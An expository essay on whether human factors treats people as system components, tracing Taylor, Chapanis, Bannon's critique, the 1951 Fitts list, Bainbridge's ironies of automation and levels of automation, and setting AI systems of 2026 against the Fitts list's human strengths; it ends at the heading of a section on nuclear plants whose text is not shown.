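# Whether human factors treats people as system components, and what this means for designing autonomous systems

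## What human factors is, and the charge that it treats people as components

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the discipline that studies how people interact with the other elements of a system and applies the results to design. Its practitioners work on cockpits, control rooms, hospital equipment, office chairs, software and shift schedules. Some measure bodies and forces, some study attention, memory and decisions, and some look at how organisations divide up work. The two names are synonyms, according to OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia of workplace safety, though some people in the field use them for separate but complementary things.

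The International Ergonomics Association, the field's world body, gives the standard definition of human factors in its guide *Core Competencies in Human Factors and Ergonomics* (2021). By this definition, the discipline seeks to understand how people interact with "other elements of a system", and its practitioners design to "optimize human well-being and overall system performance". The association's council adopted this definition in August 2000 (FEES, *What is ergonomics?*).

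The word "other" in the definition implies that people are elements of the system, as machines are, which gives some support to the suspicion that the field treats people as parts. But the definition has two goals, system performance and human well-being, and the second would make no sense for a part such as a pump.

Critics have complained for decades that the field loses sight of well-being in practice. They say it reduces the person to one more component, with a reaction time, an error rate and a list of limits. Taking the component view means describing a person in a system only by the inputs, outputs, limits and error rates that the design needs.

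### Pig iron and landing gear

Human factors grew partly out of the work of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who timed and analysed manual labour. *Principles of Scientific Management* (Taylor, 1911) describes a workplace in which managers plan each worker's task at least a day ahead and usually write down what to do, how to do it and the exact time allowed. A worker who does the task correctly within that time earns 30 to 100 per cent more than the ordinary wage.

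Taylor's first illustration is the loading of pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel Company. A gang of about 75 men carried 92-pound iron bars up a plank and into railway cars, averaging 12½ long tons per man per day. Taylor and his colleagues concluded that a first-class man should load 47, or more than 1,100 bars a day instead of about 300. They watched the gang for three or four days, picked out four men who looked strong enough, looked into their habits and ambitions, and began with one whom Taylor calls Schmidt. Schmidt's pay would rise by about 60 per cent, from $1.15 a day to $1.85, for nearly four times the output. He also had to lift, walk and sit down to rest exactly when a supervisor told him to, and not talk back.

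Taylor did not regard this as mistreatment. He insisted that no task should go at a pace that injures a worker's health, wanted management to carry half of the responsibility, and expected the men to end up happier. But he took the planning away from them. He held that in almost all the mechanical trades, the man best suited to do the work is incapable of understanding the science behind it, so one type of person should plan the work and another should carry it out. Later critics who write about Taylorism mostly mean this separation of thinking from doing.

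The field's other root is military, where psychologists instead fitted the equipment to the people using it. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of how the field has thought about human error, describes the work of Alphonse Chapanis, who in 1942 became the first psychologist at the US Army Air Force's aeromedical laboratory. The Boeing B-17 bomber was having an unusually high number of crash landings. Chapanis found that the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical, close together and used one after the other. Pilots busy with a landing were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. He put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever and a wedge shape on the flap lever. In 1947, Paul Fitts and R. E. Jones showed that many other "pilot errors" were problems of cockpit design. This work virtually eliminated errors of this kind.

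Unlike Taylor, who fitted the man to the task, Chapanis changed the lever rather than the pilots. But he relied on a very limited description of a pilot, as someone who will confuse two identical switches under load. That description treats the pilot as a component, and the design based on it made landings safer.

### Bannon's charge

The version of this complaint that people still cite comes from Liam Bannon, then a computer scientist at Aarhus University in Denmark. His *Discovering the Human Actors in Human Factors* (1989) argued that traditional work in the field often reduces the human to "another system component", with a limited attention span and a faulty memory that designers must account for. He made the case again in a 1991 book chapter, "From Human Factors to Human Actors". The change from "factors" to "actors" summarises most of his proposal, which is to treat people as regulating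 and coordinating their own behaviour rather than as elements in somebody else's calculation.

Bannon argued that studying a person as a set of information-processing mechanisms leaves out motivation, personality, values and beliefs about work, although all of these bear on what makes a job a good one. The vocabulary of computer design made this worse. Designers called people "naive users" even though those people knew their own work well and the designers did not. An office worker he interviewed in 1983 told him that someone who learns a system by rote can memorise the steps but never expand from there, while someone who understands it a little can reason out the next step, an ability that instructions consisting only of steps do not use.

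Bannon also objected to how human factors specialists worked in companies. They typically supplied a task analysis, specifications and some retouching of the interface after the engineers had fixed the design. He partly blamed the specialists, who he thought often seemed unwilling to understand the whole product. He was also uneasy about new research on the "programmable user model", a planned simulation of a user with a general architecture of human cognition. A designer could learn about human constraints by programming the model, which seemed to Bannon to support the idea that nobody needed to meet the actual users.

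He linked all this to the field's history. He traced a central strand of the field to Taylor, though he added that its more openly accepted founders are Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, whose motion studies were closer to research and further from the needs of business. Much of the early work, he wrote, served management and constrained workers' freedom.

Bannon granted that human factors work "undoubtedly has merit" and had improved many existing systems, and that some researchers did study motivation and the desire for meaningful work. His claim was about most of what appeared in the journals. He did not count articles, so the claim rests on his own reading of the field, and Bannon (2011) called the 1991 chapter a "short polemical essay". *Reimagining HCI*, his later article on human-computer interaction, gives a more favorable history of the field. It describes how some human factors researchers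 in the 1970s and 1980s began to warn against too much automation and to design for human strengths as well as weaknesses. That shift was well under way when he wrote the 1989 essay, but he said little about it there.

### Four remedies for human variability

Hollnagel and Dekker, who have both worked on safety for decades, make a more recent version of the charge in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024). They trace the field's difficulties to the view of humans as parts of work systems. People look variable and unreliable next to machines, so the field tried to remove the variability, mainly through training, procedures, design and automation. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that these tools work only because people vary what they do, so each tool can enlarge the problem it is meant to solve. They call this an irony, a usage they take from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on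 automation.

Hollnagel and Dekker compare training to Procrustes, the innkeeper of Greek legend who stretched his short guests and cut down his tall ones to fit an iron bed. Training makes people "shorter" when it gives them only the competence that the task requires, and "longer" when it stretches their skills to suit a machine that nobody could run by intuition, such as a nuclear power plant. They find the shortening in Taylor, whose principle, as they summarise it, was to train people for the specified performance and nothing beyond it. Taylor's own wording is kinder ("train, teach, and develop the workman"), but the instructions given to Schmidt fit the summary well enough. Shortening leaves people unprepared for situations outside the specification, as happened to the Boeing 737 MAX pilots whom nobody had told about a piece of flight software.

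The paper distinguishes throughout between work-as-imagined, which is how designers, managers or colleagues suppose people do a job, and work-as-done, which is how people actually do it. A written procedure belongs to work-as-imagined, and it always differs somewhat from work-as-done because nobody can foresee every condition. When an organisation explains an accident by saying that someone broke the rules, it assumes the rules were complete and correct. But Hollnagel and Dekker say there is ample evidence that departing from a procedure can be safer than following it, particularly in unusual situations.

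The same gap appears in design. Their example is a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods of anaesthetic teams who received new technology for monitoring patients on cardiopulmonary bypass. The new equipment made the teams improvise more. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure with it, technicians had to plug in the cables, label every channel, zero the transducers, assign the channels to a window with a fixed scale and then call up that window before each operation. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time.

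Hollnagel and Dekker want to keep variability "within acceptable limits" by understanding how people work, without forcing compliance. A conventional practitioner might well agree with that much. The paper does not estimate how often variability rescues a system compared with how often it causes the trouble. Without such an estimate, its case that people's adjustments are necessary is stronger than its case for any particular amount of freedom to leave them.

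### Approve or reject

Their argument about automation is more formal. A finite automaton is a machine that five things describe completely:

$$A = (I, O, S, \lambda, \delta)$$

Here $I$ is the set of inputs, $O$ the set of outputs and $S$ the set of internal states. The rule $\lambda: S \times I \to S$ gives the next state for each combination of state and input, and $\delta: S \times I \to O$ gives the next output. Hollnagel and Dekker say that any computer program fits this description.

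Suppose a program drafts a list of twenty payments, and a person, the overseer, has to clear the list before the money goes out. The screen has two buttons, so $I$ = {approve, reject}. While the list is waiting, "approve" moves the system to the state "paid" and "reject" moves it to "cancelled". The overseer finds that nineteen payments are correct and one, on line 14, is wrong.

1. The rules $\lambda$ and $\delta$ cover only the members of $I$. If a person does anything else, the machine may have no rule for it, in which case it does nothing or falls back to a default state. Or it may register the act as some input that the person did not intend, and end up in a state that nobody anticipated. "Approve all but line 14" is not in $I$.
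2. The person and the machine together therefore function properly only if the person always answers with a member of $I$.
3. The person's answer depends on what the machine displays. So the designer has to make sure that every display leads the person to one of the permitted answers.
4. Something that takes in a limited set of displays and returns one of a limited set of answers, according to a rule, is itself a finite automaton. The designer has had to model the overseer as a second machine, wired to the first.
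5. Real people read the same display differently depending on the context, and no designer can list all the readings. To make the model hold, the design has to restrict what the person can do. Menus are the everyday case.

If the overseer approves the list, the wrong payment on line 14 goes out, and if they reject it, nineteen people wait for their money. They can also work around the screen, perhaps by rejecting the list and entering the other nineteen payments by hand. This workaround is the sort of variability that Hollnagel and Dekker have in mind, but the log will show it as a plain rejection. An error rate calculated from that log won't reflect the overseer's judgement about line 14.

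This argument seems exactly right about interfaces, but it is weaker evidence of how designers regard people, because a light switch also has two inputs and nobody feels diminished by it. An "edit" button would solve the problem with line 14, but it wouldn't help with a payment that is correct on paper but that the overseer knows is in dispute. However many buttons the designer adds, they cover only what somebody imagined. A text box makes $I$ far larger, but some later step still has to turn the sentence into an action for which the system has a rule. Whether the overseer has another way to act, and the time and authority to use it, matters more than the number of buttons.

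Hollnagel and Dekker end with what they call the Worker-as-Imagined, the person such designs presuppose. This worker is mostly compliant, and creative when necessary, although the design has hardly any formal place for that creativity. Their modest practical advice is to ask the people who do the work which obstacles the organisation puts in their way and what the stupidest thing is that it makes them do.

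### What the field can answer

The field's stated aims are very different from Taylor's. *Principles and guidelines for human factors/ergonomics (HFE) design and management* (2021), by the International Ergonomics Association (the field's world body) and the ILO (the United Nations' labour agency), makes the safety, health and well-being of workers its top priority. Another of its five principles calls for workers' full participation in designing systems and detecting problems. Stated aims are weak evidence about practice, however. The same guidelines describe a stage of development at which companies may trade human factors off against its cost, and an annex calls human beings the "least predictable component" in work systems. That phrase is part of an argument for designing around human needs, which shows that people with good intentions can easily describe workers as components.

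The field's treatment of error is a better answer. Read and colleagues distinguish several perspectives on error. In the mechanistic perspective, human behaviour is fairly predictable, and an analyst can calculate how reliably a person will perform. In the systems perspective, the analyst studies how the parts of the whole system interacted. This can explain an accident in which nobody made an error, because people at various levels, including managers and regulators, behaved normally but together moved the system past the edge of safe operation. Read and colleagues credit the older error methods with helping people learn from near misses and build systems that tolerate mistakes. But they repeat the objection that counting errors supports a picture of humans as unreliable components in need of control or replacement, and none of the error methods they reviewed takes the systems perspective.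 Systems methods developed alongside them. Read and colleagues think the field has worked under several perspectives at once for three decades, without one replacing the others. If so, Bannon's description fits part of human factors and is wrong only if it is read as covering the whole field.

The field also has a branch, organisational ergonomics, that takes up much of what he found missing. It deals with structures, policies and processes, and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society of Australia's *What is Ergonomics?* lists work design, teamwork and participatory design among its topics. This branch is younger than the physical and cognitive ones. The ILO and International Ergonomics Association explain that it emerged when practitioners recognised that good design alone does not produce good performance. In their view, a human-centred workplace requires designers to care about the welfare,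 motivation and interest of the people who do the tasks, as well as their capabilities and limits.

As the B-17 suggests, modeling a person as a component for one purpose is different from treating them as nothing more. An engineer placing a brake pedal needs leg lengths and braking forces, not the driver's beliefs about work. Any useful model leaves things out. The harm comes when people use the model for decisions it wasn't built for, such as what the job should consist of or whether to keep the person at all. It also comes when the model replaces the people, which was Bannon's worry about the programmable user. So a reaction time in a design document is little evidence by itself that the designers treated people as mere components. That also depends on what else they knew about the person and what they decided based on the number.

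It is less clear how far these answers apply to automation. Human factors research on automation is still mostly about the immediate interaction between people and technology in the main task. Companies also take the field's advice on interfaces more readily than its advice on job design or function allocation (deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines). The parts of the discipline that best answer Bannon therefore seem to have the least influence on who does what once a machine can run by itself.

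### Designing the work as well as the machine

Sociotechnical design means designing the technology and the organisation of work together, instead of fitting one to the other. In their guidelines, the ILO and International Ergonomics Association describe a work system as a technological part, a human part and an environment, in which a change to one may alter the rest. The aim is joint optimisation, an arrangement that serves both the people and the technology. They call the opposite "leftover design", in which people receive the tasks that the technology cannot do or that the first design overlooked. Such tasks may suit nobody, and they tend to produce errors, boredom and vacancies that are hard to fill. The two organisations are optimistic that well-being and performance rise together, and they describe good human factors design as good business. They may usually be right, but Taylor also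 thought that his scheme was good for everyone, and joint optimisation offers no obvious rule for cases where the two goals conflict. The guidelines provide a rule for those cases by ranking workers' safety and health first.

In participatory design, the people who will use or work with a system share in the decisions about it. Bannon contrasted users as objects of study with users as active agents in the design process, and he gave both a democratic and a practical reason for wanting them to be active agents. Interviews and observation often fail to capture what people need, because people cannot easily judge a system they have never experienced. They need a mock-up or prototype to try. The users then say what they require and evaluate the result, while the specialists act as consultants. Bannon saw a promising start in some Scandinavian projects, but he warned that designers and users would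 find it hard to work out the common vocabulary they need.

Human oversight is the assigned task of monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it goes wrong, and the overseer is the person who carries it out. An overseer in the loop, like the one with the twenty payments, must act before the system produces any result. An overseer on the loop watches a system that runs by itself, and can correct or stop it. Either way the job is mostly mental. The ILO and International Ergonomics Association point out that automation and artificial intelligence separate operators from the work, so that they see it only in symbols. To do the job, operators must be able to find the information they need, understand it, and predict how the system will respond to their actions. Bainbridge had already found it odd that designers automate a task because the machine does it more reliably than the person,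 and then ask the person to check the machine. The overseer has to be as steady as a component for hours and then, with little notice, be inventive in ways the design made no provision for.

Bannon's charge is so general that it is hard to settle for a whole discipline, but four questions make it easier to settle for one system at a time.

- Do the designers describe the person only in the machine's terms? Reaction times and error rates are unobjectionable in themselves, so the weight falls on "only".
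- Is the job whatever automation left over? Somebody may have thought about the person's tasks as a whole, or the tasks may simply be those that resisted automation.
- Does the design assume a fixed human response? The two buttons are a mild case. A more serious one is a system that stays safe only if a person does the right thing within a set time.
- Did those who do the work have a say? An interview counts for little if the engineers had already fixed the design, and a prototype that users could change counts for a good deal more.

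## The 1951 air traffic control report: dividing tasks between people and machines

In 1950, American officials were planning a future air traffic control system and had not settled how much of it people would run. The Air Navigation Development Board paid ten psychologists, including Paul Fitts and Alphonse Chapanis, to study this and related problems. Fitts, by then at Ohio State University, edited their report. The group interviewed staff at control centres, surveyed sixty controllers and wrote a first draft in ten days that August. More than 25 other specialists then sent in suggestions.

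*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) is mostly a programme of research on subjects from cockpit dials to radio speech. The pages people still cite are about function allocation, which means deciding what machines should do and what people should do. The psychologists thought this question came before all the others, because nobody can sensibly decide to build a machine without some view of the answer.

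### Four jobs for a controller

All the aircraft arriving at an airport need the same runway. Controllers in 1950 kept the waiting planes circling in stacks and usually moved them down one at a time, which occasionally caused delays of several hours. Better equipment would obviously help, but it could either assist the controllers or take over from them. Fitts and colleagues described four possible roles for people in the future system:

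1. Under fully automatic control, nobody operates the system, and people only build and maintain it.
2. Under automatic control with human monitoring, people watch the machines and take over in an emergency.
3. Under semi-automatic control, machines do most of the work, while people routinely perform certain critical functions that call for reasoning, planning or judgement.
4. Under primary control by people, controllers do most of the critical tasks, as they did in 1950, but with much better equipment for analysing, sending and displaying data.

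They did not pick one of the four, but they argued at length against the second, in which people monitor machines. Watching a machine that hardly ever fails makes people bored and inattentive, and some fall asleep. A controller who has to take over also needs to know where the traffic is and where it was shortly before, and a bored controller won't know. They called monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping someone alert. They advised having machines monitor people instead, for instance with equipment that makes it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They also recommended that people's tasks be active and interesting in themselves.

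Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that supervised the work, wrote in the foreword that some readers might dispute the report's claim that people are poor monitors, and that research could settle the question.

### Eleven statements and one rule

Fitts and colleagues compared people with the machines of the day to help planners choose between the roles. Their eleven statements became known as the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

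| People appeared to be better at | Machines appeared to be better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Reacting quickly to control signals, and exerting great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly and then erasing all of it |
| Storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part when it is needed | Reasoning deductively, which includes computing |
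| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some of the report's statements about people and machines rested on measurements. The human eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. In one experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft by their instruments, and an autopilot would have started much sooner. The psychologists admitted that other statements were little better than informed opinion. They also limited the comparison to "present-day machines" because they could not foresee what engineers would build later.

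The list is famous mainly for a rule it does not contain, that designers should automate whatever machines do better and give people the rest. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) gives this as the list's literal reading. Fitts and his co-authors wrote only that few rules for such decisions existed and that more research would help. But such a list naturally suggests the rule, and something close to it is standard practice. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the American professional body, describes engineering psychologists as working backwards from a system's goal to its functions, then predicting whether automation or people would perform each one more reliably and economically.

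In symbols, let $h_i$ be how well a person performs function $i$, and $m_i$ how well a machine performs it. The rule is

$$\text{give } i \text{ to the machine if } m_i > h_i, \text{ and to the person otherwise.}$$

If better performance of any function improves the whole system, this allocation is the best possible only if every $h_i$ and $m_i$ stays the same whether people or machines perform the other functions. Most later criticism is about that condition, but the earliest well-known objection was to comparing $h_i$ with $m_i$ at all.

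### Jordan's objection and Fitts's second thoughts

N. Jordan, writing in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 1963, accepted the facts in every version of the list but argued that anyone who makes people comparable to machines will end up replacing them. To compare a controller with a machine, a designer needs a measure that applies to both, such as speed, force or number of errors. A description of the controller in those terms is also a specification, and engineers can generally build something that meets a specification better than a person does. Jordan wrote of the person, in a passage de Winter and Dodou quote, that "we do not really need him any more".

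Jordan instead proposed treating people and machines as complementary. Machines are consistent but inflexible, and people are flexible but not reliably consistent, so a designer should consider how to combine them rather than ask which is better.

Fitts had seen the difficulty a year earlier. He wrote in 1962 that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could presumably use the model to build a device that performs it as well or better. Where no such device exists, this "simply indicates our ignorance of the answers to fundamental problems of psychology". By then he had also lost confidence in his own list, saying he had fallen into a trap by trying to make one and calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

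On this view, the left-hand column of the table lists abilities that nobody understands yet, and it should get shorter as psychology improves. De Winter and Dodou think the argument is fallacious, because the list includes human abilities that nobody can describe mechanically. Their reply seems weak, because the 1951 text says that judgement "appears to be unique in the human" but also that this kind of ability "has not yet been built into a machine". The word "yet" implies that a machine might one day have it, which is most of Jordan's point. But complementarity has a similar problem. Jordan's contrast between flexible people and consistent machines more or less summarises the Fitts list, and it holds only as long as machines stay inflexible.

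### What automation leaves for the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) asked what job designers leave for human operators, mainly in process plants, where operators keep a continuous industrial process running. Designers who think operators are unreliable will try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, perhaps with little support. The remaining job generally includes watching the automatic system and either taking over when it goes wrong or calling someone who can.

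Taking over control requires skill. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level quickly and smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced operator makes the output swing above and below the target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become a novice again. People also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

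Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. Those who controlled a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to react quickly to an alarm has no time for that. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run such plants by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire those skills.

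Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm is therefore needed, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

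Her more serious point is that even a perfectly attentive person could not check a more reliable machine. The computer uses more information and decides faster, so the operator can't follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for these decisions, it is hard to see why the operator should overrule it when they disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

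She also mentioned a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Operators who keep their skill know that they can cope if they have to. Without it, the job is very boring but very responsible, and gives them no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility requires.

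Bainbridge proposed several remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Automatic systems should fail obviously, instead of compensating for a fault until it is beyond control. Where people need to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer may have to work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. None of these remedies is cheap, and the systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice.

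### The substitution assumption

Two decades later, Dekker and Woods (2002) argued more generally, in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, that any method built on the substitution assumption will fail, however much anyone refines it. This is the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, as it did for the anaesthetic teams who had to rebuild their "normal" screen before every operation. A designer who only counts which tasks went to people and which to machines has missed this main effect. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation can get along together instead of who does what.

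An example with invented numbers shows how the assumption can mislead. Suppose a plant has 1,000 routine disturbances a year and ten abnormal ones that only a person can deal with. The automatic controller would mishandle one routine disturbance, and a person would mishandle three. An operator who runs the plant every day would mishandle one of the ten abnormal disturbances.

Under the rule, the machine handles routine disturbances and the person handles abnormal ones. The expected result is 1 + 1 = 2 failures a year, compared with 3 + 1 = 4 if the person handles everything. But the operator now gets hardly any practice, and may mishandle more of the ten abnormal events as a result. If they mishandle five, the plant has 1 + 5 = 6 failures, and the company would have done better not to automate. If they mishandle two, the plant has 1 + 2 = 3 failures, which is fewer than without automation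 but more than expected. If they mishandle three, the plant has four failures, the same as without automation.

So the rule can still give the right answer when the substitution assumption is false. Dekker and Woods's argument shows that a designer can't rely on the rule, but whether it fails in a particular system depends on how much worse people get, which somebody has to measure.

### The defence

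De Winter and Dodou think critics have treated the list unfairly. They regard it as a good scientific theory because it is simple, applies to many kinds of work, and captures what they call "the most important regularity of automation". Engineers in aviation, robotics and car design tend to automate routine work and leave diagnosis and planning to people. De Winter and Dodou also cite a 1997 review in which practitioners still named the list, or a variant of it, as the most widely used method of function allocation.

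De Winter and Dodou's best evidence is the 1951 report itself, which they suspect few of its critics have read. Thirty-two years before Bainbridge's paper, it warned against assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and "take over" when these break down. It also said that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand. De Winter and Dodou rightly find it ironic that later writers presented these points as discoveries.

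Their case is weaker when they quote the report's warning against "exclusive use of the 'machine' model" of human behaviour. The warning comes from Thomas Gordon, a University of Chicago psychologist who reviewed a draft, and Viteles quoted it in the foreword. The main text is less careful about comparing people to machines. In the chapter after the list, Fitts and colleagues treat the controller as a link in a communication system and use information theory to describe how much information that link can carry. Elsewhere they describe a pilot holding an aircraft steady as an "error-reducing servo", a mechanism that corrects its own deviations. Gordon's warning seems to be a response to such passages.

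The other half of the defence is that the critics give engineers nothing to use. De Winter and Dodou write that theories of complementarity give no guidance on whether to automate a given function, and are so general that no evidence could count against them. This has some merit. A team still has to divide up its work, and "get along together" does not help an engineer decide whether the software should reroute aircraft around a storm.

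But de Winter and Dodou also say that the list, taken as a theory, explains decisions engineers have already made and is not meant to guide new ones. If so, it doesn't show what engineers should automate either, since correctly predicting that they automate whatever machines do better gives no reason to think they should.

Some critics have given definite answers, too. Bainbridge gave a rule that engineers can apply directly. If a process can fail within a few seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic whatever it costs, and if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, offers another scheme, developed over more than a decade of teaching engineers who wanted clear criteria and often saw the human as a "mere disturbance". She sorts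 tasks by whether they need practised skill, rules, knowledge or expertise, and by how uncertain the situation is. Keeping an aircraft level is a skill-based task with good sensors and little uncertainty, so a computer should do it. Deciding to land on the Hudson River after losing both engines, as the captain of a US Airways flight did in 2009, required knowledge under great uncertainty. *Function allocation in complex systems*, by researchers at Sheffield and Leeds, gives a more procedural answer. It recommends making allocation an explicit early stage of design, based on evidence and repeated as the design develops, with many of the people affected taking part.

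On the four questions about whether a design treats people as components, the 1951 report does better than the rule that others took from it. The report describes controllers largely in the language of machines, but it also says their job should be interesting, which would not matter if they were only components. It rejects the assumption that a person would step in correctly when automation failed. Psychologists did all the writing, but they asked sixty controllers for their opinions and reported that many controllers considered fifteen years a long time to do the job. Hollnagel and Dekker describe Fitts's programme as an attempt to make people perform more reliably, like the machines beside them. That description is hard to reconcile with Viteles's foreword, which endorses the principle that "machines should be made for men; not men forcibly adapted to machines".

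The rule fails on all four counts. It describes people only by how they score against a machine, and it assigns them whatever tasks remain. It also treats $h_i$ as fixed and doesn't require anyone to consult the controllers.

### Levels of automation

The four roles of 1951 were a rough scale, and later researchers made finer ones. The best-known, which Cummings reproduces, has ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The overseer with the twenty payments was working at level 5, in the loop. At level 6 the overseer would be on the loop, because the system can act without the person's approval.

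A designer can choose a different level of automation for each stage of a task, such as gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Researchers say the degree of automation rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages. Experiments can therefore address the question left over from the invented plant, which is how much worse people get at handling failures as the degree of automation rises.

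*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) combined data from 18 experiments to examine how automation affects routine performance, performance after the automation fails, workload and people's awareness of the situation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also left people less aware of what was going on and worse at recovering from failures. Johnson (2025), writing about the design of industrial systems, still treats this trade-off as established. The losses in awareness and recovery were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and started to choose actions.

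This supports Bainbridge and counts against the substitution assumption, since the people in these experiments did worse at one task because a machine had taken over another. It does not show that less automation is safer overall, which depends on how often the automation fails and how bad the failures are. Both differ greatly between a power plant and a parking aid.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the result would carry over to real workplaces. In an earlier exchange, they had agreed with another researcher, Kaber, that models of this kind may not describe operators in complex systems, which leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. They then tested the trade-off with professional operators in realistic simulations of a nuclear control room, and reported in 2020 that they could not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and two others replied that the study was not a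 proper test because it had no measure of routine performance and may have been too small to detect the effect. They added that the operators' own ratings gave the trade-off some support.

The reply makes good points, and a small study's failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. But experiments on simplified tasks are also weak evidence about a control room, where operators have years of training and work in crews whose members may catch what one person misses. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, had argued that simpler or more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could answer some of Kaber's doubts about its use in design. For now it seems reasonable to expect the trade-off when one person supervises one machine, but to be much less sure of its size in a well-staffed control room.

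### The human column in late 2026

The list compared people with the machines of 1951, so the rule's results change whenever machines do. In 2011 de Winter and Dodou cited computers that learned from examples, beat people at recognising faces in some conditions, and competed with human judgement in statistical prediction, but they still thought people were needed to keep track of the bigger picture. Three years later Cummings wrote that computer vision lagged far behind human vision, and that following a traffic officer's gestures was extremely difficult for a driverless car.

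Here is how the six human advantages look in late 2026, with a part of an approach controller's work that depends on each.

| Human advantage in 1951 | In the controller's job | AI systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint signals | Noticing a weak radar return or radio call | Electronic sensors with trained software pick up far fainter signals than eyes and ears do |
| Perceiving patterns | Seeing that two flight paths will conflict | Better than people at many kinds of recognition, but they still misread some simple pictures |
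| Improvising | Rerouting traffic around a sudden storm | They revise plans and write new software when a step fails, though they are much weaker at physical work |
| Long-term memory and recall | Remembering how this airport behaves in a winter crosswind | They draw on far more material than anyone could remember, and sometimes invent an answer |
| Inductive reasoning | Working out why delays have started to build up on Tuesdays | They learn from examples by design, and have found new results in mathematics and science |
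| Judgement | Choosing which of two damaged aircraft lands first | Often as good as specialists on written cases, but uneven, and it is hard to tell in advance when they will be wrong |

The rule gives the first task to the machine outright and the next four in most circumstances. Judgement is still in dispute. A model's general ability does not prove that it is reliable in a control tower, and good results on written cases do not justify giving it control of a runway. But under the rule, this is a gap in the test results, to be closed by more testing. The rule leaves people mostly physical work and tasks on which nobody has tested machines yet. Planners are more cautious for now. The European plan for air traffic management defines five levels of automation, and *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a paper on automation in that field, reports that planners do not expect to fully reach the fifth,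 which has no human involvement.

The AI systems also don't fit Jordan's contrast between flexible people and consistent machines, because they are flexible but inconsistent. The obvious remedy is to check their output against fixed rules, which ordinary software does better than a person. That software would serve the same purpose as the equipment Fitts and colleagues wanted for stopping controllers from putting two aircraft in the same place, but it would check an AI system instead of a human controller. Jordan and Fitts expected engineers to work from an exact description of human skill. Engineers instead trained these systems on examples, so machines took over much of what had been listed as human strengths without anyone first explaining how people do it.

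If there is still a case for keeping the controller, much of it has to come from outside the list of abilities. Bainbridge gave one reason in 1983, when she wrote that people will always have a substantial part in automated systems because the public won't accept high-risk systems with no human in them. Passengers may be wrong about which system is safer, but they are the ones in the aircraft, so their consent matters, and the list doesn't account for it.

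The 1951 report's division of tasks also leaves out value judgments. The report required the system to be safe and efficient, and put safety first, but somebody still has to decide how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth, and whether a medical flight should go ahead of a full airliner. Licklider (1960), in the influential early paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, expected people to set the goals and determine the criteria while machines did the routine work. He may have assumed that people would be better at it. The stronger reason is that the goals are theirs, and even a machine that predicted their choices perfectly would only be predicting what they would choose. The philosopher James Moor argued in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that evidence about what computers do, and with what effects, should play a significant part in the answer. Such evidence can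 show that a computer sequences landings well, but only relative to some idea of what a good sequence is.

Some later accounts of function allocation include such reasons. The definition in Usability Body of Knowledge's *Function Allocation*, a reference page for practitioners, lists human values, ethical issues and people's own wish to do the work alongside error rates and costs. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), a paper on teams of people and autonomous agents, calls for methods that consider more than who does what and treat ethics and cooperation as key elements. But listing more factors doesn't settle how to weigh them, so the designer still has to choose if the machine is a little safer and the controllers badly want to keep the work.

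Accountability is the reason that designers find easiest to satisfy badly. After a collision, an inquiry can question a controller, and an employer or a court can hold them responsible. This requires that the controller could have done something about the collision, but not that they are better than the machine at anything. Making a controller responsible but giving them nothing to do except watch would put them in the second of the four roles, which Fitts and colleagues argued against.

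## Nuclear power plants: giving operators a probability of error

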